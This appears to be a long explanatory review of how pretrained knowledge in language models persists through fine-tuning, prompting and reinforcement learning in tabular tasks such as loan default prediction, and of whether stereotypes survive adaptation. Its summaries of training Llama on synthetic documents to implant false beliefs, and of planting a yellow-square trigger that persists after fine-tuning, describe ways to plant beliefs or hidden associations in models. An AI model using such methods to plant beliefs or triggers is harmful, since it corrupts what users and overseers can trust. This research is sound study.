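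Leaving a group out of fine-tuning can preserve useful pretrained knowledge about it. *Tuning Language Models for Robust Prediction of Diverse User Behaviors* (2025) tested predictions of 37 smartphone behaviours, some of them very rare. Accuracy on the rare behaviours was 0.29 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 after fine-tuning only on the common ones, even though the second approach gave the model no local examples of the rare ones. The paper attributes the difference to imbalanced data, which led ordinary fine-tuning to favour the common behaviours.

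A change in a model's output also doesn't show that the underlying knowledge is gone. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, partly because the probabilities of all possible next words must sum to 1, so raising some lowers others. But the models could still interpret those rules when the rules appeared in the context, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

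A small bilingual model behaved similarly when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on English alone. Its written French broke down before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that. When training included French again before this deterioration, the model recovered its French immediately.

Random noise in the weight updates caused the slow loss of the representation behind a behaviour. Halving the learning rate therefore doubled the time needed to suppress the behaviour but quadrupled the time needed to erase the representation. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, could speed up the erasure, whereas a pull towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. A linear approximation of the network matched only the earliest change in output. A lender's fine-tuned model may therefore match the local default rate but still contain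 the old association, which later training or an unusual prompt could bring back.

### How much data it takes to reverse an association

*Overcoming Prior Barriers* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of examples needed to overcome a pretrained model's preference for a wrong rule. The prior barrier B is the natural logarithm of how strongly the model favours the leading wrong rule over the right one. If each example provides evidence ε on average against the closest wrong rule, the barrier adds at most 8B/ε to the number of examples the proof requires. When the model favours a wrong rule 100 to 1, B is 4.6, which adds at most about 74 examples at ε = 0.5. A preference of 10,000 to 1 only doubles that limit.

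Loans provide much weaker evidence than that. Default rates of 5% and 10% lead to the same outcome for most borrowers, so one loan to a fisherman provides only about 0.017 units of evidence for telling the two rates apart. Bringing a 100-to-1 preference down to even odds would take about 276 such loans, even without the bound's safety factor of 8. If the records can't separate the two rules, as in the two-weight example, ε is 0 and no number of loans is enough. The formula treats fine-tuning as an ideal Bayesian update, which it isn't, so it is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting how many loans are needed.

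Experiments show that the number varies widely with the task. Fine-tuning can reverse the meaning of an answer fairly easily. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a task where a model judges whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Prompted models did very poorly with the swapped answers, while fine-tuned models did significantly better.

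Filling a gap in a model's knowledge can also take few examples. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), a pretrained model the size of GPT-2 exceeded 60% accuracy on problems involving zero after training on data that included only 64 such problems, 0.64% of the total. With 1,024, it exceeded 90%. An identical model without pretraining consistently needed more examples. General language knowledge made the new material easier to learn, and the pretrained model had no strong belief that contradicted it.

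Well-established facts are much harder to overwrite. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that all supported one false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Models trained on plausible falsehoods, such as an invented recent event, used them in related tasks and defended them in debate. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

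The link between fishing and default is a loose tendency, so it is probably much easier to reverse than the law of gravity. But the lender has only 40 noisy outcomes to reverse it with, while Slocum and colleagues had 40,000 documents, all written to make the same point.

### Card transactions: prompting against LoRA

*Categorical Prior Lock-in* (Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta, 2026) directly compared the two routes in two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. The models had to generate artificial card transactions resembling those in a real log. This tests whether a model reproduces local frequencies, not whether it predicts an outcome for a given customer.

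The log contains 494 occupations, and the most common accounts for only 0.75% of records. The researchers measured the distance between the generated and real distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. This distance is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have nothing in common.

| Local data | Distance for occupation, Qwen | Distance for occupation, Mistral |
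|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| LoRA on 10% of the log | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| LoRA on 50% of the log | 0.14 | no valid output |

Pelusi and colleagues' occupation result is weak evidence for their conclusion that prompting can't update a model's prior over categories. The ten records in the prompt can mention at most ten occupations, which together cover at most 7.5% of the log, so even a model that used only those occupations would have a distance of at least 0.925. LoRA was trained on a tenth of the log, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning instead of prompting from the effect of having far more data.

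Gender is a fairer test because it has few possible values. Ten examples worsened Qwen's distance on gender from 0.13 to 0.44, while LoRA reduced it to almost 0. This pattern looks more like poor use of the examples than reliance on a prior.

Fraud makes up 0.58% of the real transactions. The prompted models generated none. After LoRA on 10% of the log, Qwen generated 12 fraudulent records in 10,000 and Mistral generated 5. These low counts may reflect a rare class keeping its prior, as in the calculation above, or they may result from the sampling settings. The researchers sampled only from the most likely continuations that together made up 95% of the probability. With these settings, a model that had learned the true rate and gave every transaction a 0.58% chance of fraud would never have generated a fraudulent record.

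The LoRA models also showed possible signs of memorisation. To check for it, the researchers measured how far each generated record was from its nearest real record, then divided the average by the typical distance between neighbouring real records. A ratio below 1 suggests copying. After training on 10% of the log, the ratio was about 0.87 for Qwen and 0.95 for Mistral, while it was well above 1 for nearly all the prompted versions. At most 0.1% of the generated records were near-exact copies. A model that generates only typical transactions would also get a low ratio, so a low ratio is a privacy warning but doesn't prove a leak.

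Fine-tuning brought Mistral's occupations closer to the local data but damaged its ability to follow the required format. After LoRA fine-tuning on 10% of the log, 41% of its attempts were invalid, with errors such as endless number sequences and invented fields. After fine-tuning on 50%, it produced no valid records in 1,000 attempts. Qwen produced no invalid records in either case.

### Training a model to accept contrary premises

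An organisation could also fine-tune a model to rely on the facts in the prompt, even when they contradict what it learned in pretraining. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tried this with GPT-4o, now an old model, in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* They fine-tuned it on 160 examples with written-out reasoning, then gave it a premise and asked whether one event would cause another, which it could guess correctly half the time.

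When the premise added something new, for example by stating that heavy rain causes a child named Timmy to eat vegetables, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60–75% to about 90%. When the premise contradicted the model's stored knowledge, for example by stating that heavy rain causes deserts to expand, accuracy stayed close to 50% even after fine-tuning.

160 examples are too few to show that fine-tuning can't teach the skill. The test prompt also invited models to extrapolate beyond the given context, so using stored knowledge was less clearly a mistake.

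To study the problem without the effects of post-training, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions of the form "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" These models failed in the opposite way. They quickly learned to repeat the place named in the premise, but never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises. The same kind of model learned a new answer format perfectly, so fine-tuning in general was not the obstacle. When the researchers mixed the contrary premises into pretraining instead, accuracy approached 100%.

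This suggests checking the lender's model for both kinds of error. A model that has learned to accept a note such as "seasonal income is normal here" should apply it to fishermen without changing its predictions for salaried teachers.

### Reinforcement learning needs to see the right answer succeed

Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model the correct outcome in every row, even if the model gave that outcome a very low probability. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model produces, so if the prior makes the right answer very rare, there may be no correct answers to reward.

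In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured this in a puzzle world where they knew the prior exactly. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of cases the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A failed attempt with the key could mean bad luck or a changed lock. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a changed lock is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. When only one attempt remains, switching tools is better once that probability passes about 44%, so the best player tries the key twice and then switches to the other tool.

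Before reinforcement learning, the models switched with almost exactly these probabilities, 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed the probabilities to 10% and 77%. This moved the models towards the better choice in both situations, rather than simply strengthening the familiar one, but their probabilities no longer matched the evidence.

But when the researchers limited correct, timely switches to at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining games, none of 90 training runs learned to switch on time within the usual budget. Reinforcement learning then made the switch even rarer because it kept rewarding the key.

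This happens because the algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem from that attempt's own reward. If every attempt in the group fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from them. The model can learn the new action from a group only if at least one attempt uses it and succeeds.

The expected number of groups containing a success with the new action, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn the switch. Runs had a 10% chance of learning it with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds with the new action, a group of 16 contains a success about 1.6% of the time, so reaching 35 successful groups would take about 2,200 groups. Most runs learned to switch either for all nine tested rules or for none. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs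 learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, almost exactly the number predicted. A strong penalty for diverging from the original model raised the number of successful groups needed by about half.

The figure of 35 comes from this puzzle, with models of up to 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues do not claim that it applies to other settings. A lending model that answers "yes" or "no" to default will usually produce both answers often enough to learn from past loans. The danger is greater for a system that learns from its own lending decisions, because if it almost never approves fishermen, it will have almost no examples of them repaying.

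### How much of the pretrained model a table needs

Fadlon and Bar (2026), in *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, found that pretraining often contributes little to what a fine-tuned model does with a table, although the results so far might suggest that it dominates. They took two language models with about 1 billion parameters, replaced the weights in some or all of the transformer layers with random numbers, and fine-tuned the models on five public tables covering bank marketing, house prices, incomes, heart disease and German credit.

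When trained on all the rows, the randomised models performed about as well as the pretrained ones. Keeping the first one or two pretrained layers was usually enough to match the full model, and even a model cut down to a single layer performed comparably. Pretraining gave a large advantage on ordinary text tasks, but on tables it helped most with about 128 to 512 training rows. Both kinds of model did badly with 32 rows, and the difference between them was small from 1,024 rows upward.

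Even the fully randomised models kept their pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text before the first layer. Embeddings already contain some general knowledge, for instance that fishing resembles farming. The experiment therefore measures what the later layers add, and can't show that a model works without any pretraining. German Credit also offered little useful prior knowledge to lose, since a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters scored an AUC of 0.51 without fine-tuning, about the same as guessing. On house prices, the fine-tuned models scored a perfect 1.00, which is high enough to suspect that the input rows may have contained the answer.

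An older paper, *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task* (Lin, 2024), suggests a greater role for the later layers. It compared a fine-tuned GPT-2 with a version trained from scratch on an unfamiliar decision task. The fine-tuned model relied heavily on pretrained representations, particularly in its later layers, while the model trained from scratch developed more task-specific mechanisms. The two findings are compatible because a model can rely on pretrained layers even if it could have managed without them.

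Models with equal accuracy can also make different predictions. The two-weight models fitted every record perfectly but disagreed about the salaried fisherman. Fadlon and Bar compared average performance, which 40 fishermen among 50,000 borrowers would barely affect, however wrong the predictions for them were.

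## When general knowledge improves local predictions

A prior helps when it is closer to the truth than a small set of local records is likely to be. Suppose the true default rate among the lender's fishermen is 5%, and the lender's prior has the weight of 200 imaginary loans. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of three estimates, in percentage points.

| Local loans to fishermen | Local default rate alone | Combined with a prior of 8% | Combined with a prior of 10% |
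|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With 10 loans, either prior beats the local rate. With 40, the 8% prior still helps but the 10% prior does harm. In general, if θ is the true rate, p the prior's rate, m the number of imaginary loans and n the number of real ones, the prior reduces the expected squared error when

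(p − θ)² < θ(1 − θ) × (1/n + 2/m)

For this lender, the prior can be wrong by up to 7.2 points at 10 loans, 4.1 at 40 and 2.7 at 200. So a prior is most useful when local cases are few and the local relation resembles the general one. A language model also has to interpret the columns correctly. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, the gain from column names nearly vanished when the names were on the wrong columns.

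The lender can't apply the formula because it doesn't know θ. It has to hold back some loan data and compare predictions on that data with and without the prior.

### How quickly the advantage shrinks

Researchers usually compare language models' predictions on tabular data with those of two kinds of conventional model, gradient-boosted trees and TabPFN. Gradient-boosted trees are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. TabPFN is a transformer trained on artificial tables. It uses labelled rows much as a language model uses in-context examples, but its training includes no language, so it can't use the meaning of a word like "fisherman" in its predictions.

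Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, compared five prompted language models with TabPFN-3 Plus on 32 real tables. With no labelled rows, the best language models had an average AUC of about 0.71 to 0.72. TabPFN needed 16 labelled rows to reach 0.73 or 0.75 (the paper gives both figures), so general knowledge substituted for roughly 16 labelled rows. Adding examples helped the language models much less than it helped TabPFN. Qwen3-14B's AUC rose from 0.71 with no examples to 0.79 with 64. On the 24 older tables, TabPFN's rose from 0.70 with 4 rows to 0.85 with 64 and was still improving.

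The zero-shot scores are somewhat inflated because, when a model ranked cases backwards (an AUC below 0.5), the researchers counted 1 minus that AUC. This is equivalent to reversing the ranking, which a lender with no labelled cases wouldn't know to do. The paper also proposes a complexity threshold above which zero-shot prediction stops being useful, but derives it from artificial tables generated by random neural networks. General knowledge can't help with such tables, so the threshold probably means little for loans.

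Language models did best on free text. On eight industrial datasets with text columns, GPT-4o-mini, an old model, averaged an AUC of 0.69 using only the text and no labelled rows. TabPFN and CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, reached only 0.54 from the same text with 16 labelled rows. Detailed notes from loan officers are a better reason for a lender to use a language model than numerical columns are.

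Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, estimated how many labelled rows a conventional model needs before it overtakes a prompted one. In a graduate course, 126 students tested GPT-4.1 nano and mini on 18 business tables. A conventional model's error tends to fall along the curve a × N^(−b) + c as the number of training rows N grows, while the error of a prompted model with a fixed prompt stays at some level e. The two are equal at

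N* = (a / (e − c))^(1/b)

In 86% of 70 comparisons, a conventional model overtook the language model within the available data, even when Ding chose the best of eight prompts for each table after seeing the results. Gradient boosting did so on every table except one artificial one. Among crossovers that fell within the range of sizes tested, the median was at about 6% of the training set.

These were small, cheap models, and a moderately better language model could stay ahead for much longer. The constant c is the lowest error the conventional model can reach. With b = 0.5, halving the distance between e and c quadruples the number of rows the conventional model needs to catch up. The large models that Ma and colleagues tested still had a slight lead over the best conventional methods at 100 rows, though the large models' prompts included those rows.

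Ding also found that the small models depended on exact values. Replacing each number with its decile, from 0 to 9, pushed their predictions towards chance on the tables where they had done well. A logistic regression trained on the same deciles lost at most 0.09 of AUC. General text contains far more information about 67-year-olds than about people in age decile 8. A lender that bins its data before prompting may therefore lose the benefit of the general knowledge it wanted to use.

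These results all come from prompted models, but Fadlon and Bar similarly found in their fine-tuning experiments that pretraining made little difference once there were enough training rows. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of both prompting and fine-tuning, also describes the advantage of pretraining as narrow and says that boosted trees overtake pretrained models as labels accumulate.

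### What training on tables added to Tabula-8B

A developer can train a language model on many other organisations' tables before a lender uses it. Tabula-8B is a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on about 4 million tables from the web. Its developers reported that it was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than TabPFN and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, when there were few labelled rows.

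In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) tested whether training on tables explained Tabula-8B's performance. They used LoRA to train the Llama model that Tabula-8B was built from on 50,000 general instructions that included no tables. They then compared this instruction-tuned model with Tabula-8B and the original Llama model on 119 classification datasets, giving each model four in-context examples.

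| Model | Further training | Mean accuracy | Margin over guessing the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | None | 47.7% | −9.4 points |
| Sibling | General instructions | 58.6% | +1.6 points |
| Tabula-8B | Tables | 63.5% | +6.5 points |

The sibling achieved 69% of Tabula-8B's gain over the original model, so a model can make most of the gain without any training on tables. Learning to follow instructions may not account for the same share of Tabula-8B's own gain, because instruction training and table training may have improved different things.

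The last column also shows that little of the accuracy came from learning about the cases. On yes-or-no tasks, Tabula-8B's median margin was only 2.5 points. It scored 94.9% on a stroke dataset, the same score a model would get by predicting "no stroke" for everyone. Likewise, a lender with a 5% default rate can reach 95% accuracy by predicting that every borrower will repay.

Tabula-8B had a much larger margin, 34 points, on tasks that involved choosing which of four ranges a number fell into. The sibling's margin was 5.6 points, but rose to 25.8 after training on 10,000 examples in this format. Those examples came from real tables, so the sibling had also learned from some tables. The remaining difference came from stock prices and similar financial data, where Gorla and Puduppully found test answers in Tabula-8B's training data. On the other tables, the two models had nearly equal margins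 of 6.5 and 6.7 points.

The contamination extended beyond finance to a dataset on women's employment, for which the training data contained all 753 test rows with their answers. The researchers checked for leaks only in datasets on which Tabula-8B had done very well, so they can't say how common leaks were overall. A lender choosing a model of this kind should ask for results on private tables, compared with always predicting the most common outcome and with an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

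### Why many columns cause trouble

Prompted models are particularly weak on wide tables. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) put whole small tables into single prompts for Claude Opus 4.6, which had no tools for running code. They first tested for memorisation by leaving every row of one class out of the examples. A model that learns only from the prompt can't predict a class that doesn't appear there, yet Claude correctly labelled nearly all the rows from the omitted class in two famous datasets, on irises and breast cancer.

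They then tested several common explanations for poor performance. Separating the classes more clearly helped Claude far less than it helped conventional methods. Neither rounding long decimals nor asking for fewer predictions at a time made a difference. When the researchers included the answer as one of up to 60 columns, Claude almost always found and copied it, so the text format did not explain the poor performance either.

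The number of columns did affect Claude's performance. The researchers replaced the original columns with random weighted sums of them and varied the number of sums. More sums preserve more of the original information, and eight conventional methods held steady or improved as the number grew. Claude got worse, and from about 16 columns upwards, it did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common class.

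Random sums also remove the meaning of the columns, so this experiment measures how well a model learns from examples when general knowledge is useless. The results suggest that a prompted model may rely on its prior when given a loan table with 20 meaningful columns, since it combines many columns poorly when it has only examples to learn from. They don't show that it will fail on such a table. Garnelo's company makes Nexus, one of the specialised tabular models that the paper recommends instead, but the comparison with conventional methods doesn't depend on Nexus.

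### When the local relation has changed

Even a large set of records can mislead if it describes a different population. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a second fishing town. The new town may have more fishermen, which is a shift in the features, or fishermen with the same incomes and loans may default more often there, which is a shift in the relation between features and outcome. The lender can't detect the second shift from its old records, however many it has.

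In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used US census data to study changes in the relation between features and outcomes. They predicted whether people earned over $50,000, had stayed at the same address for a year, or had public health insurance. For each task they trained models on one state and tested them on another, which gave 7,650 train-test pairs across the three tasks. Most of the loss in accuracy came from changes in this relation rather than in the features.

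The researchers trained a small neural network on features that a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model produced for 20,000 people from the first state. They scored predictions with macro F1, which weights both outcomes equally. In the 500 pairs where the relation had changed most, the language-model features raised the network's score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 points for moving to a new home, but lowered it for health insurance.

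They then trained the small network further on 32 labelled people from the second state. In those 500 pairs, this raised the health insurance score by 5.4 points, to 2.2 points above XGBoost. Across all 2,550 insurance pairs, the average gain was only 1.2 points, so a few local cases helped most where the relation had changed most. The training method made little difference, and LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning.

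The paper describes this further training only for neural networks, so part of the lead over XGBoost may come from the extra cases rather than the language model. The researchers used another 32 labelled people from the second state to choose the settings, so a lender copying the method would need 64 local cases, including enough defaults to learn from.

This result is from 2024 and used a small model, and no one appears to have repeated it at this scale with a current model. Later work shows that the underlying problem remains. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that models built for tables generally performed worse after a shift, with the largest drop when predicting childhood lead exposure across socioeconomic groups. In *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), a predictor built on Californian census records overstated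 mean income by 8.0% in Massachusetts and 28.6% in Alabama.

### Turning the prior into an input that a lender can check

In most adapted language models, general knowledge from pretraining is mixed into every prediction, and nobody can remove it to see what changes. Some recent methods keep it separate from local evidence.

Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, ask a language model for just one thing, a score for how relevant each column is to the outcome. They then train four kinds of conventional model on the local records, using the scores at several strengths. In a regression, for example, each column's penalty is multiplied by

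(score)^(−α)

where α is the strength. At α = 1, a column with a score of 0.1 gets ten times the normal penalty, so the regression uses it only if the records strongly support it. At α = 0 the scores have no effect.

To reject bad scores, the method divides the local records into parts and predicts each part with models trained on the others. Some of the models always ignore the scores. The final prediction is a weighted average of all the models, using the weights that gave the best held-out predictions. When the researchers inverted the scores to favour the least relevant columns, the system performed about as well as it did without scores.

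Good scores helped most when there were many columns and few cases. They reduced classification errors by 26% on a leukaemia dataset with 189 patients and 1,000 gene measurements, but by only about 1.5% on a dataset of German loans. A theorem limits the harm from bad scores to a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. That margin is ten times wider at 100 records than at 10,000, so the guarantee is weakest when a lender has few records and therefore the most reason to want a prior.

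The held-out test also averages over all borrowers, so relevance scores that hurt predictions only for 40 fishermen could pass it. However, a relevance score can make a model use occupation more without indicating whether fishermen default more or less often than others. The model has to learn that from the lender's records.

Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, also extract the direction of each column's effect. They give a language model ten unfinished sentences per column, such as one about the impact of income on default, and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is log(0.3/0.1), or 1.1. The average of the ten scores becomes the prior for that column's coefficient in a Bayesian regression, and their standard deviation sets how uncertain the prior is. The regression then updates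 the coefficients using the local records.

In tests on 15 tables, certain groups were removed from the training data so that it no longer represented the population. On average, the priors closed 42% of the gap to a model trained on representative data. On a well-known credit table, the prior raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.79 for representative data. However, the 42% average counts every harmful result as zero. On a bank marketing table, the prior lowered AUC from 0.78 to 0.65. Counting such losses in full reduces the average to about 34%.

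The paper describes no step for rejecting a bad prior, so only the local records can correct it. This is hard when the language model gives the same wrong answer to all ten sentences, because the resulting prior is narrow. On data from a power plant, the mean squared error was 510 with the extracted prior and 24 with a generic prior centred on zero. A held-out test on the unrepresentative records might not catch such a failure, because the prior matters most for the groups those records leave out. The lender would need some cases from the missing groups, like the 32 people from the second state in the census study.

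Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, instead put local evidence into the prompt. They trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on the records of 24,000 credit card clients. For each new client, they then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the client's values for the eight most important features, 12 labelled examples and the forest's predicted probability of default. This raised AUC from 0.72 with the plain prompt to 0.78. Nearly all the gain came from the forest's probability, since cutting the features to eight had left AUC almost unchanged.

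No fitted weight controls how much Claude relies on the forest's predictions, so this method has no way to reject a bad prior. If Claude gave little weight to the forest's probability for fishermen, the lender could find out only by comparing Claude's predictions with the forest's.

### When a plain local model does as well

The random forest in that experiment had an AUC of 0.79 alone, slightly better than the combined system. The combined system caught more of the clients who later defaulted, 49% compared with 37%, but its published scores imply that it flagged about 19% of clients, while the forest flagged 12%. A lender can also catch more defaulters by lowering the forest's cut-off. The F1 score balances missed defaulters against false alarms. A forest trained to give more weight to defaulters had an F1 score of 0.54 on a larger test set. The combined system scored 0.52.

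Datta and Prahallad also tried the reverse, giving Claude's predictions to the forest as extra features. The forest's AUC fell by 0.002, which was not a significant change. Claude's predictions were based on the same columns and added nothing that the forest couldn't already extract from them.

In a case like this, a lender that uses the language model gains nothing and risks bringing in a false belief about fishermen. Each prediction also costs money, while a trained forest costs almost nothing to run. The case for a language model is much stronger when the lender has no repayment records yet, or when much of the useful information is in free text.

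Equal accuracy across 50,000 borrowers doesn't show which model to use for the 40 fishermen. The plain model also has too few fishermen to learn from, so it relies on what it learned from the lender's other borrowers, perhaps those with similar incomes and loans. That is also a kind of prior, but the lender can trace it to its own records. Two defaults in 40 loans are too few to show whether the language model's prior is accurate enough to help. Unless the lender has other evidence that the general pattern holds in its town, the plain model is the safer choice.

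## Whether stereotypes survive fine-tuning

A lender that does fine-tune a language model needs to know whether the model's stereotypes will affect its lending decisions. Researchers have disagreed about this for years. Some hold that a pretrained model's biases persist in every task it is adapted for, so its developer has to remove them. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) called this the bias transfer hypothesis. Others hold that the fine-tuning data determine how the adapted system treats each group, so whoever supplies the data is responsible.

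The dispute is about the link between intrinsic bias and downstream bias. A model has intrinsic bias if it is more likely to answer "women" than "men" when asked who struggles to repay loans. The bias is downstream if the lender's fine-tuned system then rejects more women who would have repaid.

### Measuring the gap between groups

Suppose the lender's model decides on 100 men and 100 women, of whom 80 men and 60 women would repay.

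| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 82 of 100 (82%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.22 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 72 of 80 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 0.10 |
| Approved, of those who would default | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 0.20 |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates between the groups, and this model has a gap of 0.22. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates both among applicants who would repay and among those who would default. Some papers add those two gaps, which gives 0.30 here, and others average them, which gives 0.15. Equality of opportunity is a weaker standard that considers only applicants who would repay, where the gap is 0.10.

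Equalized odds and demographic parity can conflict. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would satisfy equalized odds but still have a demographic parity gap of 0.20, because more of the men would repay. To close this gap, a lender would have to reject some men who would repay or approve some women who would default. A demographic parity gap alone therefore does not show that a model relies on a stereotype.

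### Early experiments with text and images

The first results suggested that developers could fix bias before fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin and Barbieri (2021) found that an extra round of training against bias could reduce a model's bias on tasks it was later fine-tuned for.

Steed and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion with RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model. They fine-tuned it on about 400,000 online biographies to identify which of 28 occupations each person had. The biographies contained no pronouns, but the researchers knew the original ones, so they could compare how often the classifier was right about men and women. Before fine-tuning, they altered the pretrained model in several ways, such as adding random noise or applying an algorithm that removes gender associations.

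The algorithm weakened the model's own associations between pronouns and occupations, but the fine-tuned classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even a model with random weights and no pretraining showed almost the same pattern of gaps across occupations (a correlation of 0.93). In a regression, the share of women among an occupation's biographies explained most of the gap, while the pretrained association explained very little.

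The random-weights result shows that the biographies alone can produce the gap. Pretraining may still contribute, since two sources containing the same stereotype could each produce the gap alone.

A second task showed the influence of pretraining more clearly. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, using about 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and measured how often it flagged harmless comments that mentioned a group. They then removed every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern), but the pattern disappeared in the model that started with random weights (0.09). The pretrained model labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, which the researchers suspect it had learned from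 insults on the web.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found similar persistence in image classifiers. In one experiment, they pretrained a classifier on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. They then fine-tuned it on photographs of dogs and cats with no people in them, so nothing in the fine-tuning data corrected the association. When a person appeared in a test photograph, the model was still more inclined to answer "dog".

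They also planted an artificial association by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures used in pretraining. The classifier remained sensitive to the squares after fine-tuning on pictures without them. When the researchers scattered squares at random across the fine-tuning pictures, full fine-tuning removed the association, but training only the last layer did not fully remove it.

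Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured how much local data it takes to correct an association. They pretrained one image model to distinguish men from women and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise other attributes. The gender-trained model produced a larger gap in false positives between men and women than any of the others on four of the 11 attributes, but not on the other seven.

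Pretraining mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when the attribute was harder to see than gender, and when there were few examples. The gender-trained model's extra bias disappeared after about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Small changes to the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the gap in false positives. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. When Wang and Russakovsky raised that share to 30% in the fine-tuning photographs, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.27 with no loss of AUC. Raising it to 40% cut the gap to 0.05 but lowered AUC from 0.88 to 0.85. Giving more weight to the existing photographs of women, instead of collecting new ones, achieved part of this improvement.

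Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation in the biographies, but the pattern of gaps hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94). They attribute this to the different words the biographies still used to describe men and women. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) got the same result when they repeated the experiment with BERT, a similar model. But when they also deleted the 75 words that BERT most closely associated with "he" and "she", the gap shrank in every occupation. They write in the abstract that even slight changes to how often words occur together have a significant effect, but their rebalancing experiment contradicts this.

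Deleting the column for sex from a lender's data, or adding more loans to women, may not be enough to remove gender stereotypes from the model. Other columns, such as occupation or family role, can also indicate an applicant's sex.

### Why these findings are compatible

The experiments differ in what the fine-tuning data contained about the association in question.

| The local data contain | Example | Result of fine-tuning |
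|---|---|---|
| The same association | Biographies that describe male and female surgeons differently | The gap appears with or without pretraining |
| Nothing about the association | Comments that mention no identity groups, or pet photographs without people | The pretrained association remains |
| Evidence against the association | Yellow squares scattered at random, or more women with bags under their eyes | The association weakens, if there are enough examples and the relevant layers can change |

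The middle row shows the two-weight loan model again. Salman and colleagues use the same argument about linear models to explain why a bias can persist.

The result in the bottom row holds only under some conditions. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues used a model that had learned to associate men with old faces and women with young ones. They trained only its last layer on a balanced set of old and young men and women, and the bias remained. The earlier layers had presumably already mixed age with gender, so the last layer had no clean measure of age.

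*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on language and image tasks, using models that included Llama 2 and Mistral, and found no consistent pattern of LoRA being less fair. LoRA increased the differences between groups in some cases, but it was often as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer. LoRA can change more of a model than training only the final layer does, but less than full fine-tuning can. A lender can't infer from the choice of LoRA alone that its system will preserve more bias.

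### Balancing a model before it sees the records

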